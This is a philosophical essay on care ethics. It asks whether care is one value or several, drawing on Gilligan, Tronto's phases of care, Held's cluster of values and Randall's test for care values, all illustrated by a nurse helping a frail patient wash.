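# Is Care One Value or Many? Care as a Practice, the Search for a Single Principle, and Design for Care

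## What is being asked when people ask whether care is one value

Care ethics is a family of moral views that philosophers and psychologists have developed since the 1980s. It starts from dependence, need and the relations between particular people. Care ethicists agree that care matters morally, but they disagree about what they are praising when they call it good. Some think care is one value, some think it is several, and others look for a single principle that underlies everything carers owe.

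Suppose a nurse on a hospital ward is helping a frail man wash. He wants to do it himself, standing at the basin, but he is unsteady and may fall. The nurse can draw the curtain around the bed space or leave it open. If she draws it and waits outside, he can wash in private, but nobody will see if he starts to fall.

A colleague who says afterwards "that was good care" might mean that the man did not fall, that he washed his own face, that strangers did not see him naked, that the nurse noticed he was cold, or that he will trust her tomorrow. These may be separate goods, or one good described in several ways. If the nurse had gripped his arm throughout, he would have been safer but less independent. Would the care have been better in one way and worse in another, or just better or worse on a single scale?

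### Where care ethics came from

In her essay *In a Different Voice*, first published in 1977, the psychologist Carol Gilligan (1985) criticised Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. Kohlberg had derived six stages of moral judgment from a long-term study of males only. The stages ran from self-centred reasoning, through loyalty to social convention, to universal principles of justice. Women typically scored at stage three, where being good means helping and pleasing others. Gilligan pointed out the paradox that the care and sensitivity people had always praised in women now marked them as morally immature.

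Gilligan interviewed women in and around a university, and women who were deciding whether to end a pregnancy. The university women kept returning to the wish that nobody get hurt. One of them thought it right to steal a drug to save someone else's life, but found it hard to defend stealing one to save her own. Gilligan heard in these answers a different way of framing moral problems, which she called an ethic of care. From a justice perspective, the nurse's problem is whether the man has a right to decide and whether he is taking more than his fair share of her time. From a care perspective, it is what he needs from her and how overruling him would affect their relationship. Gilligan compared the two perspectives to the drawing that can be seen as a vase or as two faces, but not as both at once.

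There is only weak evidence for a distinct women's morality, which many readers thought Gilligan had discovered. Lawrence Walker reviewed the studies that had used Kohlberg's measure and found that most showed no difference between the sexes. Where men did score higher, they were also better educated than the women in the same study, according to *From ethics of care to psychology of care*. Gilligan's fair reply, recorded by Tronto (1987) in *Beyond Gender Difference to a Theory of Care*, was that those tests measure reasoning about justice, so they cannot show who reasons in terms of care. But Jaffee and Hyde, in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation*, pooled the results of studies that did measure care reasoning. Women scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than men on care, and men scored 0.19 higher than women on justice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average woman scored higher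 on care than about 61 per cent of men, compared with 50 per cent if there were no gap.

In *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, Zakharin and Bates (2026) still found a small difference of this kind among about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States, with women scoring higher on care. However, their questionnaire asks people how well statements describe them, which is quite different from listening to them work through a dilemma.

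Tronto, a political theorist, suspected that social position might explain more than sex did. Gilligan herself had written that some women were reluctant to judge because they lacked power. Tronto pointed to interviews in which Black Americans, and Chicano, Eskimo and Indian children, voiced similar concerns about care and respect. She called this evidence circumstantial because, to her knowledge, nobody had yet tried Gilligan's method on minority groups. Her larger, philosophical complaint was that feminists who treated care as women's morality would end up defending women when they should be asking whether an ethic of care is a good moral theory.

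Gilligan never claimed a strict link between the care perspective and gender. Carse (1991) notes that Gilligan reported both women and men shifting easily between the two perspectives when asked, although women more often put care first. By 2014, in *Moral Injury and the Ethic of Care*, Gilligan was calling the different voice "simply, a human voice".

Philosophers have since built the contrast into a moral theory, or at least a recognisable set of commitments. In *The Ethics of Care*, Held (2006) begins with the claims of particular people who depend on us, such as our own children, and holds that these can be compelling regardless of universal principles. She treats sympathy and responsiveness as ways of finding out what we ought to do, provided that we reflect on our feelings and educate them. She doubts that moral reasoning improves as it becomes more abstract. She also denies that the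 household lies outside morality and politics, and she sees people as partly made up of their relations with others, many of them unchosen. Few care ethicists think this covers all of morality. Collins, in *Care Ethics*, describes care ethics as a theory of important parts of morality that other theories have neglected. Duties that come from promises or from having harmed someone fall outside it.

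### Caring about, caring for, and doing it well

The word "care" is also ambiguous, since it can mean caring about something or caring for someone. In Collins's account, you care about something, such as poverty or volcanic eruptions, when it matters to you, so that your feelings, attention and decisions change with how you think it is faring. You care for someone when you act intending to serve what you take to be that person's interests.

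It is possible to care for someone without caring very much about them. Collins imagines an old man, Frank, whose house needs upkeep. Wanda, a social worker, does the work because it is her job, and she doesn't care very much about Frank. When his son Sean does the same work out of deep attachment, Collins thinks Frank gets something that Wanda's help lacks, even if Wanda is just as quick to notice what he needs. The example leaves open whether good care contains one value or at least two. The met need and the loving attitude may be separate values, but Collins also holds that caring attitudes have their worth through their value to persons, so someone looking for a single value could say that Sean gives Frank more of it.

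Collins requires very little for an action to count as caring. A child who wraps a rock in a blanket and hushes people while it "sleeps" does care for the rock, though badly, since a rock has no interests to serve. The moral value of a caring action depends on how well it in fact serves the other's interests, with needs counting for more than other interests, and on how strongly the carer intends to serve them.

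Bennett (2023), in *Degrees of Care*, finds a similar gap between "caregiving" and "care". The words mean the same thing in everyday speech, but care ethicists want "care" to carry moral weight and give people reasons for acting. They sometimes switch between the two words without saying so, and Bennett suggests that they are often using a definition that keeps the ordinary meaning and adds a new one. Caregiving takes place whether or not the nurse draws the curtain, but to say that she cared for the man, in the weightier sense, is partly to approve of what she did. Philosophers call a concept that both describes and evaluates, such as courage, a thick concept. The question whether care is one value only makes sense for the weightier use, because caregiving, such as washing a patient, is an activity rather than a value, though people can do it well or badly.

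### Values, principles, virtues and practices

In this debate, a value is a standard people use to judge care good or bad. Privacy, for example, is a reason to draw the curtain. Privacy alone does not determine what the nurse should do, because the man's safety may be a reason to leave the curtain open.

A principle is a general statement of what makes acts right or required, and it should yield verdicts on cases. Collins describes principles as "if, then" sentences with an instruction in the second half. "If a patient can do something safely, then let him do it" is a principle, and together with the facts about the man's balance it settles whether to let him wash himself. Collins distinguishes using a principle to guide deliberation, the thinking a person does before acting, from using it to justify the act, which means giving the reason it was right. Someone who sees a toddler drowning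 in a pond should get into the water without stopping to consult a principle, though the justification may still include the value of human life. So the fact that good nurses rarely recite principles at the bedside is weak evidence that no principle justifies what they do.

Patience is a virtue, a settled trait of a person. It does not guarantee good care, since a patient nurse on a short-staffed ward may still rush to another bed and leave the curtain open. Some philosophers, including Michael Slote, treat caring as the primary virtue. Held disagrees, arguing that care ethics concerns relations between people, while virtue ethics concerns the dispositions of individuals.

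A practice is an ongoing activity with better and worse ways of doing it. In a care practice, people recognise and meet one another's needs, combining thought, feeling and action. Tronto's later work divides the process into phases. Washing patients is a practice. Nurses teach it to each other, and the man being washed takes part too, if only by saying that the water is too hot. Held concludes that care is a practice and also "a value, or cluster of values". That wording leaves open whether care is one value or several, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

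Value monism is the view that there is one basic value. A monist about the washing case might say that privacy, safety and independence all matter because each contributes to the man's well-being, and that the nurse should do whatever serves his well-being best. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, none of them reducible to another. A pluralist might say that when the nurse grips the man's arm, the safety he gains does not replace the independence he loses, even if gripping it was right.

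A monist about care can list twenty care values, as long as nineteen of them matter only for the sake of the twentieth, or all twenty matter only for the sake of something further. The length of the list therefore doesn't distinguish monism from pluralism. Whether care is one value among others is also a separate question. Gilligan's contrast suggests at least two broad moral concerns, justice and care. Someone who accepts both as basic is a pluralist about morality as a whole, but could still think that care itself comes down to a single value.

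### Three questions

Three different disputes go under the heading of whether care is one value.

1. How many basic values does care contain?
2. Do the duties of care all follow from one principle?
3. Do care values exist apart from the people who give and receive care?

The fact that care is rich and various does not establish that no principle can capture it, and the lack of such a principle would not establish that care's values lie in the activity of caring. It is easy to see why people make these inferences. In Tronto's summary, Gilligan's ethic of care differed from Kohlberg's ethic of justice in three ways: it centered on responsibility and relationships rather than rights and rules, it was tied to concrete circumstances, and it took the form of an activity rather than a set of principles. A reader who accepts all three points will tend to assume that each supports the others.

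Even if care involves many values, it may still have a single principle. "Meet the needs of the people who depend on you, as far as you can" is one principle, and it might be the source of every duty the nurse has towards the man. His needs may still be of several kinds, and privacy and safety may be good in ways that have nothing in common. Someone could also accept one value and no principle, by thinking that only the man's well-being matters in the end while doubting that any "if, then" rule could specify what promotes it. On that view, the nurse has to know him, because a rule that suited him would not suit the patient in the next bed.

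The question about existence is whether a value such as privacy would exist without people giving and receiving care. It is easily mistaken for a question about knowledge. The nurse may have learned how much a curtain matters only by washing people, but how she found out doesn't settle whether the value was already there to be found. Differences between patients don't settle the question either. A man who spent years in barracks may not mind an open curtain, and someone who thinks privacy is valuable independently of nursing can accept that respecting it requires different things with different patients.

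A pluralist can say that the values in care would exist even if nobody had ever nursed anybody. Safety and independence might be two distinct goods of this kind. A man who lives alone and falls in his bathroom has lost something, even though no carer is involved. But a monist can say that the value in care does depend on the practice. Suppose the only basic value in care is the good of the relation between the nurse and the man, and that safety and privacy matter because the relation goes badly without them. Then there is one basic value, and it exists only while the two are in that relation.

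A single principle does not show whether care is one value either. The nurse's duty to help might follow from a principle that binds everyone, including people who have never met a patient, but the trust that makes her help go well can exist only between people who have dealt with each other.

The answers do constrain one another in one way. If care contains several basic values, some may depend on people giving and receiving care while others do not, whereas a single basic value would allow only one answer. Trust between the nurse and the man plainly needs both of them, but it is much less obvious that his safety does. Anyone who concludes that care values in general depend on interaction therefore needs an argument for safety as well as for trust.

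## Care as a practice, with Tronto's phases

In *Maternal Thinking* (1989), the philosopher Sara Ruddick described raising children as a practice. *Rethinking Ruddick and the Ethnocentrism Critique of Maternal Thinking* (Keller, 2010) explains that she meant a collective activity defined by its aims. Anyone who adopts those aims has to meet the demands that come with them. Ruddick's comparisons included horse racing and natural science. A jockey who stops to admire the view is no longer racing, and holding a horse back until the last bend makes sense only because the aim is to win.

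In Ruddick's view, children demand that someone keep them alive, help them grow emotionally and intellectually, and train them to be people whom others will accept. In passages reproduced in MIT course notes, she calls people mothers to the degree that they are committed to meeting these demands, so being a mother is a matter of work rather than biology. The work produces its own way of thinking, which, according to Radical Philosophy's *Sara Ruddick, 1935–2011*, unites reflection, judgement and emotion. For example, when a parent decides whether a toddler may climb a wall, fear is part of how she judges the height.

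Critics doubted that the three demands are the same everywhere. *Constructing Maternal Thinking*, a review of Ruddick's book, points out that a jockey does much the same work in England, Italy or the United States, whereas a mother's work depends on her place and culture. Bailey (1994), in *Mothering, Diversity, and Peace Politics*, argued that Ruddick had generalised from white, middle-class American life. She compared Ruddick's list with one by the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who found that the mothering of women of colour centres on survival, identity and empowerment. These mothers could not take their children's survival for granted, and they had to teach them to value an identity that society devalued. Training a child for acceptance is also a different task when society looks down on her race.

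Ruddick kept her list despite this criticism, replying that she was making moral claims about what children deserve. But she did accept an addition from the philosopher Eva Kittay, who thought that mothers should also foster a child's capacity for joy. Keller finds it striking that Ruddick yielded to critics writing about disability and not to those writing about race. People can and do dispute the list by pointing to what children need. This is hard to reconcile with Ruddick's view that standards of truth arise within practices, and that only people who have engaged in a practice, or lived closely with those who do, have a right to criticise it. Even a visitor who has never nursed anyone can see that an open curtain is humiliating the man at the basin.

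### Why a practice, and not a feeling or a rule

Held distinguishes a practice from mere work. Someone who hacks clumsily at a tree is working, but woodcutting is a practice because it includes standards, such as felling the tree effectively. Tronto, in *Moral Boundaries* (1993), adds that in a practice thought and action are connected and directed toward an end, and that the end limits what is reasonable to do. She offers the idea of care as a practice as an alternative to seeing it as an emotion or a principle.

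Tronto objects that treating care as an emotion makes it the private possession of the person who feels it. A nurse could feel tenderly towards the man and never come when he rings. Care as a feeling is also easy to sentimentalise and to assign to women, on the assumption that they are the emotional sex. If care is a practice, anyone assessing it has to look at what the man wants, how skilled the nurse is and who decided how many nurses would be on the ward. Tronto doesn't deny that feelings matter. She generally reserves "care" for cases that involve both the activity and the disposition, so someone who checks pulses in a nursing home and thinks of it only as a job does not count as caring. Collins is more lenient and counts Wanda's dutiful help to Frank as care.

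Tronto's case against principles is less conclusive. She says that a good person strives to meet the demands for care that arise in his or her life. She argues that this takes judgments about conflicting needs and about how people are responding, which a list of precepts cannot supply. That seems right about how nurses deliberate, but it doesn't explain what justifies their decisions. Her remark about the good person is also itself a general, though vague, statement of what morality requires.

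People also get better at a practice by doing it. Utne Reader's *The Deeply Political Act of Caring* gives the example of workers in women's shelters, who are more likely than others to spot victims of abuse elsewhere because they have learned what to look for.

### A very broad definition

Ruddick's demands concern raising a child, so they do not transfer easily to the care of a frail old man on a ward. Tronto worked from a more general account. She and Fisher had defined care in *Toward a Feminist Theory of Caring* (1990) as a "species activity" that includes everything people do "to maintain, continue, and repair" their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. This world includes bodies, selves and the environment, so people can care for things as well as for each other, and care need not involve just two people. Tronto thinks the usual picture of a mother alone with her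 child is misleading, since few societies have left child-rearing to the birth mother. On the ward, the cleaner who mops up the spilled water and the laundry workers who supply dry towels are also part of the man's care.

Tronto does not count playing, making a work of art, marketing a new product or destroying something as care, though people can do some of these with a caring purpose. Protection is a borderline case because it starts from the harm that others might do, while care starts from what someone needs.

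Even so, Held thinks the definition is almost certainly too broad. It would cover retail sales, house construction and commercial cleaning, and it requires no sensitivity to the person receiving the care. She also finds it too narrow, because looking after children can and should be playful and is certainly creative. Randall (2018), in *Values in Good Caring Relations*, agrees that the definition is too broad but thinks Held chose weak examples. Shop assistants, builders and cleaners all deal with employers and customers, and those relations can be exploitative or trusting, so standards of care apply to them to some extent. His own example is a person who tends a garden of a thousand blades of grass, counting them religiously and keeping them in order. This person is maintaining his world, but nobody could learn anything about the values of care by watching him.

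The best reply is that Tronto and Fisher were describing care only at its most general level. It includes more specific practices, as the pursuit of health includes nursing and nursing includes washing a patient, and each has its own standards. Tronto also requires carers to start from the other's needs. The grass-counter fails that test because the grass doesn't need to be counted. The reply works, but it relies on this requirement to exclude a case that the definition could not. If care covers both lawns and patients, nobody should expect one set of values to fit all of it, and any argument about how many values care contains has to be about some narrower practice.

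Narrower definitions of care have drawbacks. Held reports that Diemut Bubeck limits care to largely face-to-face activity that meets needs people cannot possibly meet themselves. By this definition, a wife who cooks for a husband who could cook for himself is providing a service, not care. Leira and Saraceno (2006), in *Care*, trace a similar distinction between caring and servicing to the sociologist Kari Wærness, and they warn that the concept of care can become too partial as well as too generic. Bubeck's definition excludes the hospital laundry from the man's care. If he could just about wash himself at the basin, it also excludes the work of the nurse who washes him to save time. Aimee van Wynsberghe, who works on the ethics of robots, sets two milder conditions for a care practice. It must respond to a need, meaning something a person must have to survive or be well, and it must meet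 that need through interaction between the carer and the person cared for. Washing the man easily meets both conditions.

### The phases at the washbasin

Tronto divides care into four phases: caring about, taking care of, care-giving and care-receiving. She says they are analytically separate but connected in life. She derives a moral element from each phase, a quality the phase needs to go well.

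Caring about means noticing a need and judging that someone should meet it, and its moral element is attentiveness. The nurse sees that the man is unsteady, that he wants to wash himself and that he keeps glancing at the visitors around the next bed. Tronto draws on the French philosopher Simone Weil's idea that a person has to set her own plans aside to take in somebody else's situation, and she regards ignoring others as a form of moral evil. Her example is a boss who tells all his employees to come in half an hour earlier, knowing that some of them have children to look after. She also thinks people can attend to others only if their own needs have been met well enough, so a nurse at the end of a double shift may struggle to notice what the man needs.

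Suppose the nurse notices only that the man is dirty and might fall. She takes charge, washes him gently and expertly, and adds cold water as soon as he complains of the heat. He is too embarrassed to mention the visitors or ask for the flannel. She has been responsible, competent and responsive to everything he said, but strangers have seen him naked and he has not washed his own face.

Someone also has to take on the task and work out how to do it. Tronto calls this phase "taking care of", and its moral element is responsibility. This phase includes finding time for the wash in the day's rota and putting a stool by the basin. She distinguishes responsibility from obligation, which political theorists usually trace to promises and formal agreements. A person can be responsible because she helped to cause the need, because she is the parent, or because nobody else is going to meet it. A passing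 physiotherapist might notice the man's difficulty on Tuesday, wash him skilfully and listen to him throughout, but if keeping him clean is nobody's job, he may go unwashed on Wednesday.

Care-giving is the hands-on work, and it requires competence. Tronto usually counts giving money as "taking care of", because someone still has to use the money to meet the need. A new nurse might see exactly what the man wants and accept responsibility for it, yet not know how to steady someone whose knees are giving way, so he falls despite her attentiveness.

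Many philosophers are uneasy about making competence a moral matter. Tronto considers a teacher in a poorly funded school who is told to teach mathematics, which he does not know. She argues that trying is not enough to excuse him, because the people who assigned him could then say they had taken care of the problem while the children learned no mathematics. Randall replies that the blame may belong to the conditions that stop people from caring well. Both can be right, because care can fail without the carer being to blame, as when a patient falls in the care of a nurse the hospital never trained.

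In the phase of care-receiving, the person responds to what the carer has done. Tronto includes this phase because only the response shows whether the care has met the need. The carer may have misjudged the need, or met it in a way that causes a new problem. For example, a volunteer might bring a hot meal to a disabled woman and feed her because it is quicker, when she would rather feed herself. The moral element of this phase is responsiveness, which Tronto uses to mean both the person's reaction and the carer's alertness to it, including to the abuse that dependence makes possible. Responsiveness requires the carer to consider the person's position as that person expresses it, which may differ from how the carer would feel in the same position.

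Suppose she drew the curtain on Monday because he wanted privacy, and has done so every morning since, after checking the floor and setting out the stool. On Thursday he tells her that he had a dizzy spell and is frightened of being alone behind the curtain. She tells him not to worry and draws it anyway. She noticed a real need, took it on and met it skilfully, but she has not adjusted her care to his response. One could also call this a lapse of attention, and Tronto accepts that responsiveness requires attentiveness.

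In a hospital, different people often carry out the different phases of care. The physician officially takes care of the patient, but the nurse who washes him may notice something the physician has missed and have no authority to act on it. Tronto observes that powerful people tend to do the caring about and the taking care of, and leave the giving and receiving of care to others. She cites American figures for 1989 showing that 94.9 per cent of cleaners and servants in private households were women and 36.5 per cent were Black.

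In later work Tronto added a fifth phase, caring with, in which citizens decide together, as equals, who will be responsible for what care. She associates this phase with the quality of solidarity. In the washing case, nurses, patients and voters would have a say in how many staff the ward has and who does the washing. If they have no say, the arrangement may be unfair to the nurse even if she does everything well this morning.

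The labels vary between authors. Utne Reader and van Wynsberghe both use "caring for" in place of "taking care of", although Held uses "caring for" to mean hands-on care of a child or a sick person. Van Wynsberghe also calls responsiveness "reciprocity", to stress that the person cared for takes an active part. Tronto had explicitly distinguished the two. She associated reciprocity with Kohlberg's theory and with putting oneself in the other person's position, which assumes that the other person is much like oneself.

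### One standard or four

Tronto writes of the integrity of care, meaning that the phases and their elements have to fit together into a whole. She suggests judging care by how well they fit, rather than treating the four original elements as a checklist. On that reading, integrity is the single standard, and elements such as attentiveness and competence are parts of it.

Different ways of failing do not establish different values, although the washing case, in which the care failed in a different way each time, seems to point to several values. A car may not start because it has no fuel or because the battery is flat, and a driver who minds about both may want only to get to work. Similarly, someone looking for a single value can treat the four elements as things that all have to go right if the man is to get what he needs.

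A better question is whether an element matters when the need is met without it. Suppose the curtain has jammed shut, so the man has privacy even though nobody thought about it. If he still lacks something because it matters to him that someone notices, then attentiveness has a value of its own. A defender of the single value could answer that he lacks only the assurance that he will still have privacy tomorrow, after someone has mended the rail. The case does not settle the question, but it shows that a pluralist has to defend the claim that being noticed is good for the man, or good in itself, apart from anything it leads to.

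Scholars also disagree about whether care has four elements. Randall treats competence as part of responsiveness, arguing that responding well to someone's needs already takes ability. Held insists that motive matters. Criticising Bubeck, she imagines a carer who successfully goes through the motions while wishing the child dead, and says that this care has less moral worth than the same actions done with affection. Goodwill is not one of Tronto's four elements, though her requirement of a caring disposition may include it. Other authors give different lists, which include trust or respect.

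Whatever the right number, the count includes only some of the values that might be at stake. Ruddick's three demands are things that children need, while Tronto's elements are qualities of the people and arrangements that meet needs. A nurse can be attentive, responsible, competent and responsive and still have to choose between the man's safety and his privacy. Tronto recognises that telling people to have the four qualities is not enough to resolve conflicts, and says that care also requires some way of judging which needs matter most. She finds the most promising basis for such judgments in the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's account of human capabilities, the capacities that people need one another's help to develop. She also wants those who receive care to take part in deciding what they need.

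## Held's cluster of values and the test for membership

Held concludes that care is a practice, or cluster of practices, and also a value, or cluster of values. People need the value to judge the practice. Nurses on a ward might, for example, wash every patient by nine o'clock with the curtains open because that is quicker. They are skilled, they teach new staff to work the same way, and no patient has fallen in a year. If care were only a practice, with whatever standards its practitioners happen to hold, it would be hard to say what is wrong with the way these nurses work.

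Held compares care with justice. Courts and police forces are practices of justice, and people criticise them for being unjust, which would make no sense if "justice" meant whatever courts do. Taking an eye for an eye was once a practice of justice, and we now have developed theories of justice for judging such practices. She thinks practices of care have also changed a great deal, but with much less theory to guide them.

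Held argues that the general words "good" and "right" are not enough for judging care, because practices can fail in ways specific to care. She gives the example of a welfare scheme that is fair but callous. The state might pay everyone exactly what justice requires, while taxpayers despise the recipients and nobody asks whether they are any better off.

The comparison with justice helps explain why Held writes "a value, or cluster of values". Care is a single value when compared with justice, and she calls it "probably the most deeply fundamental value" because families have raised children without much justice but no child survives without care. Care also contains several considerations, such as sensitivity, trust and mutual concern, much as justice includes fairness and equality.

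### Judging practices that grew up under domination

Care especially needs standards because so much of it has taken place under male domination. Held points out that "mothering" a child suggests years of work, whereas "fathering" one has usually meant only begetting it. An accurate description of how people have cared for children would include this division of labour along with the tenderness. Held therefore rejects a "naturalised" ethics of care, which would take its standards from the kinds of care that have evolved.

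A loving attitude is not enough to correct the problem. Wilson argues that an ethic focused almost entirely on "feeling with" another person can help sustain patriarchal relations. Women may keep giving this attention without receiving any, so Wilson wants a feminist revision of caring in which women are also cared for.

If existing practices are suspect, it is unclear where the standards for judging them come from. Applebaum (1998) raises this difficulty about the philosopher Barbara Houston, who had argued that social conditions can deform caring relations. Calling a relation deformed implies something undeformed to compare it with. Held says that care, in the sense relevant to ethics, incorporates "the values we decide as feminists to find acceptable in it". That sounds as if the standard for choosing among the values in care comes from a commitment to women's equality and not from care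 itself. Her considered view seems to be that practices already contain good values, often unrecognised and mixed with injustice, and that reflection can separate the two.

Tronto also uses care as a critical standard, but she is less confident that it can correct itself. She says that no universal principle will guarantee that care is free of parochialism, paternalism and privilege. She thinks these problems call for politics, including a concept of justice and a society in which people can discuss needs openly and as equals. So a wife might look after her husband with great attentiveness and skill, and the arrangement could still be unfair to her. Held agrees that care needs justice, but she can also criticise the marriage on grounds of care, because she judges the relation between the two people as well as the help the husband gets.

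### Relations or character

Michael Slote treats caring as the primary virtue and starts from the carer's motives, a view Sander-Staudt (2006) describes as "agent-based". He takes it as a basic, intuitive judgment that care is morally good, and he traces the virtues of groups back to the motives of individuals. He answers the worry that well-meaning people do harm by arguing that someone who really cares about a child will find out what children need and check whether the child is getting it.

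Held thinks that a caring person must also be able to take part in caring relations. Someone who means well but is grossly unable to tell what others feel is only trying to be a caring person. Slote could accept this by counting this ability as part of the virtue. Her better argument is that two people with virtuous dispositions can still have a hostile relationship that does neither of them any good. For example, the frail man's daughter and his nurse may both be kind, patient and devoted to him. The daughter wants him washed and dressed before his visitors arrive, while the nurse wants to let him do it slowly by himself. Each comes to see the other as an obstacle, and they argue in front of him every morning without including him, a problem that a list of their good qualities would leave out.

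Trust is the clearest case. Held argues that being trusting is not a virtue in itself, because trusting an untrustworthy person may only encourage him to take advantage. Whether trust is good depends on both people and on what each understands about the other. She also thinks some faults of character are easier to see in relationships. For example, the children of a "martyr mother" either flee from their debt to her or grow up expecting deference from everyone.

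Halwani (2003) would place care ethics inside virtue ethics, arguing that a virtuous person has the practical wisdom to judge whether an intimate relationship is morally desirable. That may be a good account of who should judge, but the virtuous person still needs some idea of what makes relationships good or bad.

Held is less convincing against the philosopher Lawrence Blum, who counts care among altruistic virtues such as compassion and kindness. She says altruism is the wrong idea because the carer and the person cared for are not competing and share an interest in their mutual well-being. This fits a mother and baby better than a nurse whose shift has ended while her patient still wants to take his time. The nurse and patient may share an interest in getting on well, but if she wants to go home and stays for him, she is being altruistic.

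The philosopher of education Nel Noddings took the relational side in *Two Concepts of Caring* (1999). She argued that if the caring relation is a "primitive good", then all efforts to establish, maintain or improve such relations have moral worth. Slote objected that it sounds odd to give people moral credit for accepting care. It is odd if the credit is praise for virtue, but a patient's smile can help keep a relation going, as Held observes, whether or not he deserves praise for it.

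These arguments show that judging care involves looking at how people relate to each other, but not that relations matter for their own sake. The quarrel at the washbasin may be bad only because it makes three people miserable. Held denies that the value of trust can be divided into its value to each individual, but she gives little argument for this.

### From successful practices to values

In Randall's reconstruction, Held reaches her values by reflective equilibrium, which means going back and forth between judgments about cases and general standards, revising each until they fit. She starts with caring practices that succeed, in that the people involved survive and flourish. She then examines these practices for the values they involve, keeps those that seem essential, and uses them to judge other relations, including those between strangers.

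Held's examples of care include minding a toddler so that he neither hurts himself nor becomes too fearful, repairing trust between colleagues, dressing a wound, putting up curtains to make a room attractive and private, and arranging food aid for families half a world away. The techniques have almost nothing in common, but she says that all care involves attentiveness, sensitivity and responding to needs. She also applies these values to police work, where officers who respond to people's needs and build trust can often prevent crimes that they would otherwise have to deal with afterwards.

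Randall argues from the case of someone whose mental health is poor that a list of values need not go out of date when carers change their methods. Carers may have to try one approach after another, but throughout they need to understand what the person needs and see whether the help is working. Attentiveness and responsiveness therefore stay the same, and they explain why the carers changed their methods.

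Much depends on what counts as success. If a husband thrives while his wife wears herself out looking after him, the practice succeeds for only one of them. Randall counts the flourishing of everyone in the relation. He does not rely only on their own judgment, because a person whom others exploit for being obsequious may value the relation highly, so he wants people inside and outside the relation to discuss it.

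He also says that it is inappropriate to separate good caring practices from their values, because without the values there would be no good care. This weakens the method, because studying successful care can't show that attentiveness is essential if care without attentiveness already doesn't count as successful.

The method doesn't establish pluralism either. If practices succeed when people flourish, and values belong in the cluster because they help practices succeed, then flourishing could be the only basic value.

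### Nine candidates and three conditions

Randall finds seven candidate values in Held's book: attentiveness, empathy, mutual concern, sensitivity, responsiveness, taking responsibility and trustworthiness. He complains that she does not sufficiently justify any of them. He adds competence, from Tronto, and respect, from *The Heart of Justice* (2007) by the political theorist Daniel Engster, and applies the same test to all nine.

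A care value must meet three conditions:

1. It must be relational, so that it gives a standard for judging relations and does not reduce to one person's virtues or feelings.
2. It must stand alone. If one candidate is really a part or subtype of another, it should be merged into the other.
3. It must guide relations towards successful care. Randall often expresses this by asking whether a candidate has a "normative pull" towards caring.

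Attentiveness passes the test because a need must be recognised before anyone can properly meet it. Following the philosopher Peggy DesAutels, Randall adds that carers must watch for their own biases, since sexist assumptions can keep a well-meaning person from noticing a need. He excuses people who are honestly ignorant if they change once they learn better, but blames those who choose to stay ignorant.

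Responsiveness combines the ability to meet a need with attention to how the other person receives the help. Randall extends responsiveness to the carer's own well-being. He has in mind the philosopher Sarah Hoagland's complaint that the carer in Noddings's ethics looked like a "martyr, servant or slave". A nurse, for example, should rest because her own life matters, as well as to be fit for the next shift.

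Mutual concern exists when people treat their interests as bound up with each other's and cooperate for everyone's benefit. Two self-interested people who happen to want the same thing don't have it, since a friendship based only on self-interest is superficial. Randall admits that paternalism is awkward for his view. A parent who stops a child gorging on sweets shows no obvious mutual concern at that moment, but that hardly makes their relationship a bad one.

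Trustworthiness is the expectation that people in a relation will stay loyal and not deceive or harm each other. Randall, following the philosopher Karen Jones, distinguishes two forms. A patient can trust a nurse he has never met because nurses have a known duty to help patients, whereas a child trusts a parent's personal goodwill. Both relations grow stronger as people repeatedly care well for one another.

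The other five candidates fail for different reasons. Taking responsibility fails because Randall regards it as a product of the genuine values. People in a relation have responsibilities to be attentive, responsive and trustworthy, and taking responsibility is just acting on them. But this leaves out the important question of who is responsible for a given need. In the case of the passing physiotherapist, the trouble was that keeping the man clean was nobody's job. Tronto raised a similar objection to Held's account, and Randall doesn't answer it.

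Engster defines respect as presuming that people can understand and express their own needs, and not thinking less of them because they need help. Randall accepts that respect is relational but denies that it is a separate value, because a carer who is attentive and responsive to people's needs, including their need not to be degraded, will already treat them with respect.

He thinks competence, empathy and sensitivity are also parts of other values. Competence is part of responsiveness, while empathy and sensitivity help carers to be attentive and responsive. His second argument against these three is more interesting.

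### The torturer

A torturer can be competent. He may also be empathetic, in Slote's sense of feeling another person's pain as if it had invaded him, and so learn how to cause more of it. Held herself notes that sensitivity can help someone inflict pain more effectively. Randall concludes that competence, empathy and sensitivity do not by themselves incline a person to care, and so cannot be care values.

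The same argument would apply to attentiveness if being attentive meant only noticing a need, since a torturer can see that his prisoner is desperate for water. Randall instead uses Tronto's definition, on which an attentive person recognises a need and also "that there is a need to be cared about". The torturer isn't attentive in this sense because he doesn't think anyone should relieve the thirst. Randall acknowledges that sensitivity is only the first half of attentiveness. Attentiveness therefore passes the test only because its definition already includes concern.

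The rejected candidates could pass the test in the same way. Tronto uses "competence" to mean the ability to meet people's needs well, and a torturer who leaves his prisoner thirsty isn't exercising it. We could likewise define sensitivity as noticing what someone feels and wanting to help. Responsiveness and trustworthiness, two of the other values that pass, also rely on their definitions. A torturer who watches his prisoner's reactions closely and adjusts what he does isn't being responsive, because he isn't meeting a need. He may carry out every threat he makes, but he isn't trustworthy in the required sense, which rules out hostile actions.

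Two torturers who have mutual concern and trust each other completely can work more efficiently as a result. Mutual concern seems safer than that, since a torturer who shared his prisoner's interests would stop. But if a value fails the test whenever it can help someone torture, mutual concern and trust both fail.

Randall could reply that people who praise a nurse as attentive mean more than that she is observant. That is true, but they also mean more than technical skill when they call her a competent carer, and more than sharp perception when they call her sensitive. All three can be thick concepts, like care itself, so whether a candidate passes the test depends on how much approval its definition includes.

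The example of the torturer shows that skill and insight are not enough to make care good, but they could still be among the things that make it good. Reliable brakes are a merit in a family car, even though a getaway driver needs them too. Competence may likewise be a value in care that counts only when it comes with concern.

Randall's remaining argument is that some candidates are parts of others, but candidates can be merged in more than one way. Responsiveness, as he describes it, consists of ability and attention to the other person's response. The ability is competence and the attention is a kind of attentiveness, so we could keep those two and drop responsiveness. If, as he argues, respect is part of attentiveness because people need to be free from degradation, then trustworthiness is too, because people need carers they can trust. The same goes for anything else a person might need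 from a carer, so almost the whole list would become part of attentiveness to needs.

### Comparing the lists

The table compares the four authors' lists. Held's column combines several lists because she gives different ones in different parts of her book.

| Candidate | Tronto | Engster | Held | Randall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Responsiveness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
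| Mutual concern | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trustworthiness | No | No | Yes | Yes |
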